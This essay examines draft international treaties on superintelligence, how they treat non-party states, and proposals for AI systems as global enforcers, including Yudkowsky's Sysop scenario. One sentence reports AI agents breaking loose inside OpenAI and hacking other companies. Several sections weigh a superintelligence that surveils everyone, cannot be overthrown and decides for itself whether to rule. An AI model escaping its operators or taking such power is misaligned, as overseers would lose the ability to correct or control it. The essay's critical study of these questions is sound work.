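*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would form its Executive Council, and both would have to agree to every council decision. They could admit other countries to the council later.

The draft measures AI training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Members may not do a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, although some leading models of 2025 had used three to five times as many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no approval. Members must also keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these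 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, to remain as strict, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three.

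They justify this by the risk of extinction. They write that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent, and that nobody knows how to ensure a superintelligence would share human values. If only cautious countries stopped, others would overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimated that a pause by the United States alone might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before somebody else did. They conclude that a halt must cover every country, because one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. That danger would make all countries neighbours in Kant's sense.

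The 10 per cent figure is contested. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, only 38 per cent of researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. The figure also covers all AI development, most of which takes place in countries that would be members. Once the United States and China had stopped, a small country with a few hundred chips would pose a much smaller risk, at least at first. The estimate is a good reason for the leading countries to stop, but it doesn't determine how much force they may use against any particular outsider.

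### What a non-party would face

Under Article I, only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. Each member must also assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to prevent the development of superintelligence in other countries. Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only stops nuclear powers from helping others get nuclear weapons. A member of MIRI's coalition would also have to let other members put pressure on a friendly country outside it.

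Article VI creates a presumption against selling AI chips to non-parties. Members would also need permission to sell non-parties other advanced chips, including the processors in ordinary phones. A non-party could still rent monitored chips inside a member country, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this too. Renting seems fairer, because inspectors can check how the chips are used wherever the customer lives.

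The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects these controls to strengthen over time, because chips wear out and outsiders would struggle to replace them. It also proposes rewards for joining, including use of the coalition's computing clusters and technical help for poorer countries. It lists more penalties than rewards. Members could restrict raw materials, arrest researchers who move abroad to continue forbidden work, and ban imports of AI services from non-parties. One of the team's reasons for the import ban is that foreign firms with lower safety costs could undercut the coalition's own. This is an argument for protecting members' profits, and it would apply even to a foreign service that endangered nobody.

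Article XII covers what members may do when they have credible evidence that someone is trying to build a superintelligence. Except in emergencies, they should first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, a single member may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. The attacker may not annex territory or overthrow the government. Other members promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression.

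This order, with milder measures first, resembles modern quarantine law, but Article II makes the last step much easier to reach because members must assume that unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence. Suppose a university in a non-party country uses 100 H100 chips to train a model that translates local languages. After about four months the training would pass 10²⁴ operations, and members would have to treat the university as trying to build a superintelligence. Yet Scher and colleagues deliberately set that limit below the level at which they expected AI to become dangerous. Such a safety margin is a poor reason to attack people who never accepted it, though it is a sensible basis for deciding what members may train.

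The proportionality requirement should protect the university, but the attacker would apply it first, and the council would review the decision only afterwards. Only a member may bring a complaint under Article XI, so the university's government could not. Council decisions also need consensus, so it seems the council could not condemn an American or Chinese attack without the attacker's agreement.

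Scher and colleagues base the right to attack on self-defence, which the UN Charter recognises when an armed attack occurs. Some lawyers extend this to imminent attacks, but a training run is far from being either. A treaty among other states can't take away a non-party's right not to be attacked.

MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the draft presents the treaty as a way to avoid war. It argues that governments afraid of superintelligence might attack rival projects even without a treaty, so it is better to give them alternatives and clear limits. The argument is fair, and the limits are much better than none. But the draft would also make attacks less risky for the attacker, since the other members would have promised not to respond.

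Members may leave under Article XV, but only after 12 months' notice. During that time, a departing country must give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, members may still use Article XII against it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties.

Without such a rule, a country could join, buy chips and leave with them. But the rule also covers chips the country owned before it joined, so a country that leaves might have far fewer than it brought. A government would have to treat joining as nearly irreversible, and its decision to stay would be weak evidence of consent.

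### Whether outsiders would need forcing

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. They doubt that any government that understood the danger would reject a ban. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, they say that building a superintelligence would be suicide, and that even North Korea's leaders don't want to die. They still think countries in the ban might have to use military force against a government that misunderstood the danger and started building one.

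Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a treaty would probably need little enforcement. They start with a case in which American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. If the leaders regard these two outcomes as equally bad, they would go ahead despite the danger. A treaty could change their minds by making them more confident that China would hold back.

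Katzke and Futerman model this as a trust dilemma between two countries. Each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to race if it expects the other to race.

With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if a country thinks there is more than a one in nine chance (about 11 per cent) that the other will do the same. This supports Katzke and Futerman's view that inspections needn't be perfect. The case for holding back is weaker with more countries. Suppose 20 others could build a superintelligence, each has an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, and a single builder does as much harm as in the original model. The chance that all 20 hold back is about 12 per cent. With one more country, it falls to just under 11 per cent, below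 the one in nine threshold, and racing becomes the better choice.

The model also assumes that governments agree about the danger. A government confident of controlling a superintelligence might value being the only owner at 12 instead of 2. It would then build one regardless of what the others did, even if there were more inspections.

Katzke and Futerman answer that once leaders understand how dangerous a race is, the prospect of war may be "enforcement enough". That prospect could well make attacks rare. But a government that holds back because it fears an attack has given in to a threat, even if nobody ever carries it out.

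### A treaty to build it

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note published in January, proposes a joint project called "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation through which governments shared communications satellites. The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would then build superintelligence.

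The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight would share 15 per cent. Other countries and large companies could buy a further 23 per cent. Members would need the project's permission to train models above 10²⁷ operations, which is 1,000 times MIRI's limit.

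A non-member is "in good standing" if it verifiably keeps to the same limit and has not attacked members, by cyberattack or otherwise. It may pay to use the project's openly available models and trade in products that AI has made or designed. The project promises not to use AI to violate the country's sovereignty, and offers it a fair share of newly valuable resources and some of the remaining 10 per cent of equity. Only members may buy the most advanced chips. Countries that are not in good standing lose all these benefits and may not take part in any AI-related trade.

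Countries in good standing split half of the 10 per cent equally and the other half in proportion to population. Suppose there are 100 such countries, and one has 1 per cent of their combined population. It would get 0.05 per cent of the total payout from each half, or 0.1 per cent altogether. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and paid it all out, the country would receive $1 billion a year, or $20 per person if it had 50 million people. The American share would be $520 billion, or about $1,500 per American, although the United States would also have invested most of the money.

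Forethought calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world’s population", but defends the choice as perhaps the only feasible way to stop a single country from deciding everything. That explains why the United States might accept the plan, but it gives countries outside the group little reason to do so.

Countries with more bargaining power generally get better terms. The Netherlands would be a founder because a Dutch company is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chance that China will join. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, Taiwan would follow the rules without becoming a party. Taiwan could therefore have no founder's share in one scheme and no membership in the other without having refused either.

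### Compensation or a price

Nozick's principle would base compensation on what a country loses through the ban, whereas Forethought's payment depends on how many countries and people share it. Suppose two countries of the same size each receive $1 billion a year. One never had an AI industry, so it gains the full amount. The other closes a programme that would have earned $20 billion, so it is $19 billion short. Because the project also stops paying a country that breaks the rules, the money is better described as payment for compliance than as compensation.

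Terms for joining a treaty can be fair if a country is able to refuse them, but refusing these would be very expensive. If AGI can do nearly all economically useful work, most goods will eventually involve AI, and a ban on AI-related trade will become an embargo on nearly everything, far broader than the ozone treaty's trade ban.

The promise about sovereignty is more troubling. The UN Charter already requires states to respect one another's territory and independence. Promising this only to countries in good standing would suggest that the project might violate the sovereignty of the others. Forethought could remove the threat by making the promise to every country and keeping the equity and cheap access as inducements.

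MIRI's draft offers non-parties no payment, though Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could compensate chip owners in their own countries. The ozone treaty let members trade with outsiders that followed its rules. Under MIRI's draft, a non-party that trained nothing dangerous would still face the presumption against selling it chips, because nobody could check how a country without inspectors was using them. But a country might accept inspectors without joining, as Scher and colleagues propose for Taiwan, and the coalition could offer other non-parties the same arrangement.

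### Who judges the danger

Forethought's scheme requires two-thirds of the votes to decide whether a country is in good standing. Votes are allocated by equity, and the founders together hold 67 per cent, so they can decide without anyone else. Companies can buy equity but can't vote. If they bought the entire 23 per cent on sale, only 77 per cent would carry votes. The United States' 52 per cent would then be about 67.5 per cent of the voting shares, enough to decide alone if the rule counted only those shares. Forethought's outline of the plan prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, but its draft treaty text omits that condition.

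The founders would also be judging their competitors, and they would profit whenever a rival programme closed. Since they intend to build superintelligence themselves, they can argue only that they would do it more safely, not that it is too dangerous for anyone to build. Forethought gives serious reasons to think so. A monopoly would have time to slow down at dangerous moments, and a group of democracies is less likely to turn into a dictatorship than one country acting alone. An outsider could accept both points and still object to having no say over a project that might become far more powerful than its own government.

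MIRI's draft is fairer than the nuclear treaty in one respect, because the United States and China would accept the same training limits as everyone else. Unlike the nuclear treaty, it therefore satisfies part of Kant's principle of equality. But the two countries would not answer to anyone else. Their inspectors would approve other members' training runs, and their council could amend the treaty without the other members' consent, so a small country would have little more influence inside the coalition than outside it.

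### Who has stayed out so far

Existing AI agreements are much weaker than either draft. In July 2025 Meta declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that gives companies one way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still applies to Meta, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine companies that break the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models.

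Absent governments matter more, because no higher law binds them in the same way. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland's office published on 21 September, calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed at first, along with the president of the European Commission. Four days later, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported signatories from 26 countries, which did not include the United States or China. President Trump had meanwhile rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI.

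China had already helped found a different body, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. On 16 July, 29 countries signed the agreement to create it, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Besides China, they included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, none of which signed the September call when it opened. A government that stays out of one group may therefore have founded another, and each group can call the other's members holdouts.

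In November six countries and ten companies backed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. They gave up little by staying out, because signatories promise outside testing only "where appropriate" and the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

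Both drafts are designed for a situation in which powerful countries found a treaty and pressure weaker ones to follow it. Scher and colleagues say no agreement would work without both the United States and China. If the United States refused, the others could hardly deny it chips, since American companies design most of them. If either country refused, an attack on its data centres under Article XII could start a nuclear war.

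## The Sysop: a superintelligence as enforcer

Both draft treaties leave enforcement to governments, which would have to threaten holdouts with embargoes or attacks. In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, described a scenario in which a superintelligence would instead make it impossible for people to violate one another's rights. He called it the Sysop Scenario, after the system operator, or sysop, who runs a shared computer.

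### An operating system for the solar system

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) imagined the Sysop as the operating system for all the matter in the solar system. People would own matter and could do almost anything they liked with it, but they would control it through the Sysop, much as a program uses a computer's memory through the operating system. Someone who tried to turn his property into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error instead of a working laser, so nobody would have to catch or punish him.

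Yudkowsky argued for a single enforcer by considering the alternative in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where most people live as software in separate communities called polises. If attack is easier than defence, one aggressor is enough to start a war. If defence is easier, a ruling class could create trillions of minds inside a polis and torture them, and nobody outside could stop it. Yudkowsky called this the "hell polis" problem.

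He also compared the arrival of new superintelligences to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new one has a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor is about 63 per cent after 100 of them and about 95 per cent after 300. The argument is convincing if new superintelligences keep appearing and the earlier ones can't protect everybody else. A league of well-behaved polises might provide that protection without a Sysop, though it would still have to watch for hell polises.

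Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to let every living person either become software and receive a six-billionth of the solar system, or stay on Earth as they were. People could refuse almost everything the Sysop offered except its supervision. It would keep watching Earth, unobtrusively he hoped, so that nobody there could start a hell polis or torment an artificial mind on a home computer.

He thought the AI should decide whether to become a Sysop, and he listed findings that would count against doing so. One was that the frustration of people who "just plain hate Sysops" might outweigh the frustration of people in hell polises. This treats a refusal as one harm to weigh against others. A trillion possible victims would outweigh 5,000 people who hated the Sysop, and it would not matter that the 5,000 had never agreed.

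### Whether anyone could leave

Members of a mailing list argued about the idea on 15 March 2001. In *Sysop vs. Liberty*, Worley (2001) objected to a machine controlling what he could do with his own computers. He preferred living free at the risk of destruction to living safely in a cage. But anyone an aggressor might attack would bear the same risk, and some of them might have chosen safety.

Yudkowsky had challenged critics to name one concrete thing that people should be able to do but a Sysop would forbid. Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, suggested leaving. He asked whether one person, or two friends together, could go to a separate universe and leave the Sysop behind for ever, and whether everyone could abandon it by unanimous agreement. He worried that the Sysop would have to keep improving itself to out-think any conspiracy, and that over unlimited time it might change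 in unforeseen ways.

Yudkowsky replied in a message also titled *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001). He wrote that if something broke the scheme, the superintelligence would stop being a Sysop, and people could leave "Sysop-free". He added that torture and child abuse might then return to the universe, but that the alternative would have been extinction.

This lets people leave after the Sysop has failed, but Fehlinger had also asked about leaving while it was working. Yudkowsky's fear of a hell polis suggests that this would usually not be allowed, since even one person who left could create minds and torture them. It might not be allowed even if everyone wanted to leave, because those minds would not exist yet and could not vote.

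Another member, Emlyn, had pointed out that nobody knew what the Sysop would forbid. Yudkowsky answered that what mattered was how strongly people expected it to decide correctly. Estlund's question about the boss applies here too, because someone can expect a machine to be right and still deny that being right entitles it to rule.

In December 2001, Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked." He said he was giving it up because he couldn't explain it to a substantial minority of people, who kept imagining the Sysop as a tribal chief handing out favours. He had not concluded that the scenario was wrong.

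Yudkowsky now supports the worldwide ban on superintelligence that his 2025 book proposes. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times profile, opens with his first meeting with the reporter, when he said AI had a 99.5 per cent chance of killing the reporter. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), by Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Duncan Sabien, describes how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI this year and then hacked other companies.

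In 2001, as now, Yudkowsky believed that one bad superintelligence anywhere could ruin everything, and that someone must therefore stop it everywhere. He hoped then that a good superintelligence would do this, and now he wants governments to do it before anyone builds a superintelligence. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post by someone who recalls hearing him present the Sysop to an audience of five, understates this continuity when it describes his career as a change from advocate of AI control to "doomer".

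### Rules that do not wear out

Human regimes weaken because rulers die, their successors want different things, foreign armies invade and subjects rebel. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence could remove most of these causes. An institution run by AI could then pursue a chosen set of goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and they assume that people learn how to give AI the goals they intend.

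Such an institution would first have to preserve its goals. It could store entire minds that understood those goals, keep copies in many places and use digital error correction to repair any damage. It would also have to keep acting on the goals as its AI systems learned new things. For a hard decision, it could explain the situation to a fresh copy of an original system, whose values would not have had time to change. It could also brief several copies differently and have them discuss the answer.

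A large group of AI systems could outvote members whose goals had changed at random. Suppose 11 systems judge a case, and each has a 10 per cent chance of having drifted from the original goals. If they drift independently, the chance that most have drifted is about one in 3,400. Voting gives much less protection if the same experience has misled them all. A very cautious institution could avoid such experiences by banning any reasoning that might change its values, even if this ended progress in philosophy. Finnveden and his co-authors hope that few institutions would do so.

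Finally, the institution would have to prevent disruption. If most of the world's economic and military powers set it up, it would have the resources to watch everyone else as closely as necessary. Finnveden and colleagues think this might require only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution of similar strength, or leaving to settle empty parts of space. Stopping people from settling space would remove an option Locke took for granted when he wrote of founding new commonwealths where there was room.

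These methods would also preserve any mistake the founders made about what to forbid. But the founders could preserve a procedure instead of a fixed list of rules. One goal Finnveden and colleagues mention is to keep making civilisation's decisions democratically. An institution built around that goal could last just as long and still change its policy on holdouts.

Relying on a single guard also creates a danger. One participant in another discussion, *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, feared that the Sysop might run into something deadly while searching for threats, and that everyone would die because it had kept them from scattering. Another replied that the Sysop would warn people. A warning would help only if people had time to act on it and somewhere to go.

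### Agents that obey a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes much milder AI enforcement, in which each state's AI agents would obey their own government unless an order would breach a designated treaty. For example, if a state had joined a treaty against cyberattacks on hospitals, its agents would refuse a general's order to shut down a foreign hospital's computers but would still carry out the general's lawful orders.

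No central superintelligence would be necessary. The treaty would bind only the agents of states that had consented to it, so a non-party could keep using any agents it liked. This fits the rule that a treaty creates no duties for non-parties. It would also leave members exposed to non-parties' agents, which is the problem the Sysop was supposed to solve.

Members could still put pressure on a holdout. The article suggests that middle-sized powers might admit AI agents to their markets only if the agents meet certain standards, much as the ozone treaty restricted trade. If members had agreed on export controls, their AI agents would refuse to help anyone evade them, even an official who wanted to make an exception for a friendly non-party.

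States would need a way to check one another's agents without exposing military secrets, and an agent might look for loopholes in the text. The proposal also does not address agents that private companies use. These are serious gaps, but a government that joined would at least have actually consented, and its agents would be carrying out a promise it had made.

### Many communities under one guard

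Fewer people might refuse a framework that let them live in almost any way they chose. Robert Nozick defended this idea in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. In his thought experiment, anyone can create a world by imagining it, and its inhabitants can imagine better worlds and move to them. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can think of another stable world where they would rather live.

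The person who imagines a world is not allowed to specify what its inhabitants want. Bader explains in *The framework for utopia* that every world would otherwise be stable, because its creator could make its inhabitants think it the best possible world. Founders who design minds to approve of their framework would be cheating in the same way.

In real life, Nozick's worlds become communities that people can found, join and leave, and a minimal state keeps the communities from attacking one another. People want different things, so there would be many utopias. But moving costs money and means leaving friends, so a community may keep its members only because leaving is too hard. Bader therefore counts stability as evidence of a utopia only when people can leave without losing anything and nobody has forced them to stay.

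Nozick called people who would force their way of life on everyone imperialists, and wrote that they would reject the framework as long as anyone disagreed with them. Imperialists may still found a community and run it by their own principles if they leave other communities alone. Bader defends this restriction by asking which wishes people can all satisfy together. Two groups can each live by their own religion but can't both convert each other.

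He admits that people can choose their community but not the framework around it, so the framework imposes its ideals on anyone who would prefer another. His argument works well against imperialists but less well against people who want to live outside the framework without imposing anything on anyone, because others could grant that wish if it endangered no one.

Nozick's idea has become popular among people thinking about life after superintelligence. Forethought treats it as one possible form of "viatopia", a condition in which society is on track for a nearly ideal future without yet knowing what that future is. Forethought's provisional list of requirements for viatopia includes keeping many futures open, which a holdout might welcome, and making the arrangements too stable for anyone to overturn easily, which a holdout might fear.

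In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) considers how such a world could go wrong. If the borders between communities are too open, one culture may use AI-written propaganda to take over the rest. If they are too closed, each community can trap its members and might design new ones who never want to leave. Ramsahoye favours borders that people can cross but a hostile culture can't easily overrun. An enforcer would then have to protect each community from its neighbours while keeping a way out for its members, and many communities would resent the second task.

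### A private world built to hurt someone

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) takes the division further and would give each person a private utopia. An AI advocate would represent each person and build the world that person would want. Baseline rules would forbid unwanted torture and the use of private worlds as weapons.

Thomas Cederborg objected that an advocate could obey such rules and still hurt someone in another world. Suppose Bob believes that a good AI must punish heretics, and Steve is a heretic. Bob's advocate may not touch Steve, and may create only minds that are enthusiastic about existing. So it creates "OldSteve", a version of Steve who believes he has a duty to exist and suffers terribly because of how his own mind works. Nobody tortures OldSteve, but Steve considers OldSteve to be himself in the sense that matters, and finds his suffering horrific.

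Roko replied that other AIs could police the advocates, and that the advocates need never learn that particular outsiders exist. Bob could hardly order a copy of Steve if he had never heard of him, so this would stop the attack on Steve, but perhaps not an attack on heretics in general. Cederborg thought it hopeless to write rules that a cleverer opponent could never get around, and preferred to give people a say over what any powerful AI aims to do to them.

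Roko also suggested that people could block an activity in someone else's world by giving up as many resources as it used. Cederborg answered that a group with modest needs could use this to kill. If everyone has 100 units, ten people could together give up 900 to shut down the worlds of nine people they disliked and still have 10 units each. Roko conceded that he had no fully satisfactory answer to how much say people should have over one another's worlds.

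The dispute matters for holdouts who ask only for privacy. A community can be entirely separate and still do things inside its borders that outsiders have strong reasons to prevent, and nobody can check for this without looking in.

### A kind master

All these schemes assume that a powerful AI can be a good guardian. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people would be unfree even under a good guardian. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, even if it never does. For example, a dog with a kind owner may roam the house freely, but only as long as the owner allows it.

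A friendly AI that interfered only for people's own good would be like a benevolent dictator. Another possible reply is that the AI might only carry out what people had decided. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he thinks power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can check it when they disagree and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, and it would have the power to harm people even if it never wanted to.

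The best reply starts from Yudkowsky's argument, made in December 2001, that the motives of a nonhuman mind could be as solid a safeguard as a physical law. Nobody thinks gravity dominates people, because it can't decide to treat them differently tomorrow. If an enforcer could only block the acts on a published list, whoever wrote the list would hold the power. Pettit accepts that power is not arbitrary when the people under it can effectively contest its decisions. By that standard, people would need courts that could overrule the enforcer and votes that could change the list.

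Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such fixed limits into a superintelligence, and warns that they would make any error about people's interests harder to correct. The first doubt is reasonable, since nobody has shown how to build them. The reply also works better for members than for holdouts. If only members can vote or go to court, then holdouts live under a list that other people write, and Sparrow is right about them even if the machine follows the list faithfully.

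### A valley of 5,000 people

Suppose an AI enforces three rules worldwide that ban attacks on others, weapons of mass destruction and unsupervised training of powerful AI. The 5,000 people of one valley refuse to join because they believe no machine should have authority over human beings. They farm, and they breed better crops in a small biology laboratory.

The laboratory runs 2,000 experiments a year. One year, an employee plans three that would produce a deadly virus. Human inspectors who couldn't tell which three were dangerous might have to close the laboratory, or seal off the whole valley if the valley kept them out. The AI can lock the equipment for those three experiments and leave the other 1,997 alone. The members then can't justify closing the laboratory or the border, because a milder measure works. Nozick's argument for banning risky activities also covers fewer people, since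 the enforcer can often tell who is about to do harm and leave everyone else free.

To find the three experiments, however, the AI has to examine all 2,000. Someone could also move the equipment into a barn, so the AI may need to watch barns too. Suppose it watches everything and has to assess 100 acts per resident each day, or 182.5 million a year. If it blocks one harmless act in a million, it will block about 183 harmless acts along with the three dangerous ones, and over 98 per cent of its interventions will be mistakes.

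The AI could make far fewer mistakes, and intrude much less, by watching only equipment that can produce a catastrophe. If the valley has four machines that make DNA and no large computers, the AI could monitor those four machines and check whether anyone brings in more, without listening to people in their homes. It could also delete everything harmless without showing it to anyone, and it could promise this more credibly than any police force could. But the residents refused because they don't trust a machine with this kind of power, so the promise will reassure them less than it reassures the members. The residents might prefer giving up the four machines to having them monitored, and the members should let them choose.

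Suppose giving them up costs the valley $2 million a year in lost harvests, or $400 a person. Full compensation would cost each of the 8 billion members about a fortieth of a cent a year, but nothing forces them to pay it. Unlike the tenth person in the project worth 100, the valley can't sell its consent, because the AI can enforce the rules without it.

The founders could make up for this by promising compensation before anyone knows who will refuse, and by letting an independent court set the amount. They could then have the machine enforce the payment along with the rules, since a machine that can stop the valley's experiments can also prevent the members from withholding the money.

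Kant's refuser could at least move away from his neighbours. The valley's residents may have nowhere to go outside the enforcer's reach. Even if they settled another planet, the members would want the enforcer to go with them, since a distant colony could build weapons too. The members can let the residents keep their own laws, schools and courts, and charge them no dues, but the residents will still live under the authority they rejected.

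Mistakes would also be harder to escape. Suppose the founders' list of dangerous organisms wrongly includes a harmless mould that the valley needs to make cheese. Under an ordinary government, an inspector might ignore the violation, a jury might acquit the cheesemaker, or she might keep breaking the law until parliament changed it. An AI that blocks every violation removes all these remedies. With the methods that Finnveden and his co-authors describe, the error could last for millions of years.

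Regular reviews would make the mistake much less likely to last. If a review every 20 years had an even chance of correcting it, the chance of the mistake surviving ten reviews would be one in 1,024. People in the valley, including those born later, would need a right to request a review without joining the framework. Reviews can also go wrong, and removing a dangerous virus from the list for a week could do more harm than banning cheese for a century. Exempting one mould should therefore be easier than repealing the ban on biological weapons.

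The members may be tempted to add rules because the enforcer is so precise. If a father in the valley beat his child, an AI watching the whole valley would see it. Yudkowsky's Sysop would stop him, and many people would think it should, because the child has not refused anyone's protection. The three rules don't allow the enforcer to intervene, since the father endangers nobody outside the valley. If the members add a rule for this case, some of them will then propose rules about the valley's schools or its treatment of animals. Governments today leave many such things alone partly because policing them would cost too much. An AI could enforce each new rule for almost nothing, so the valley would have to rely on the founders having made it hard to add rules.
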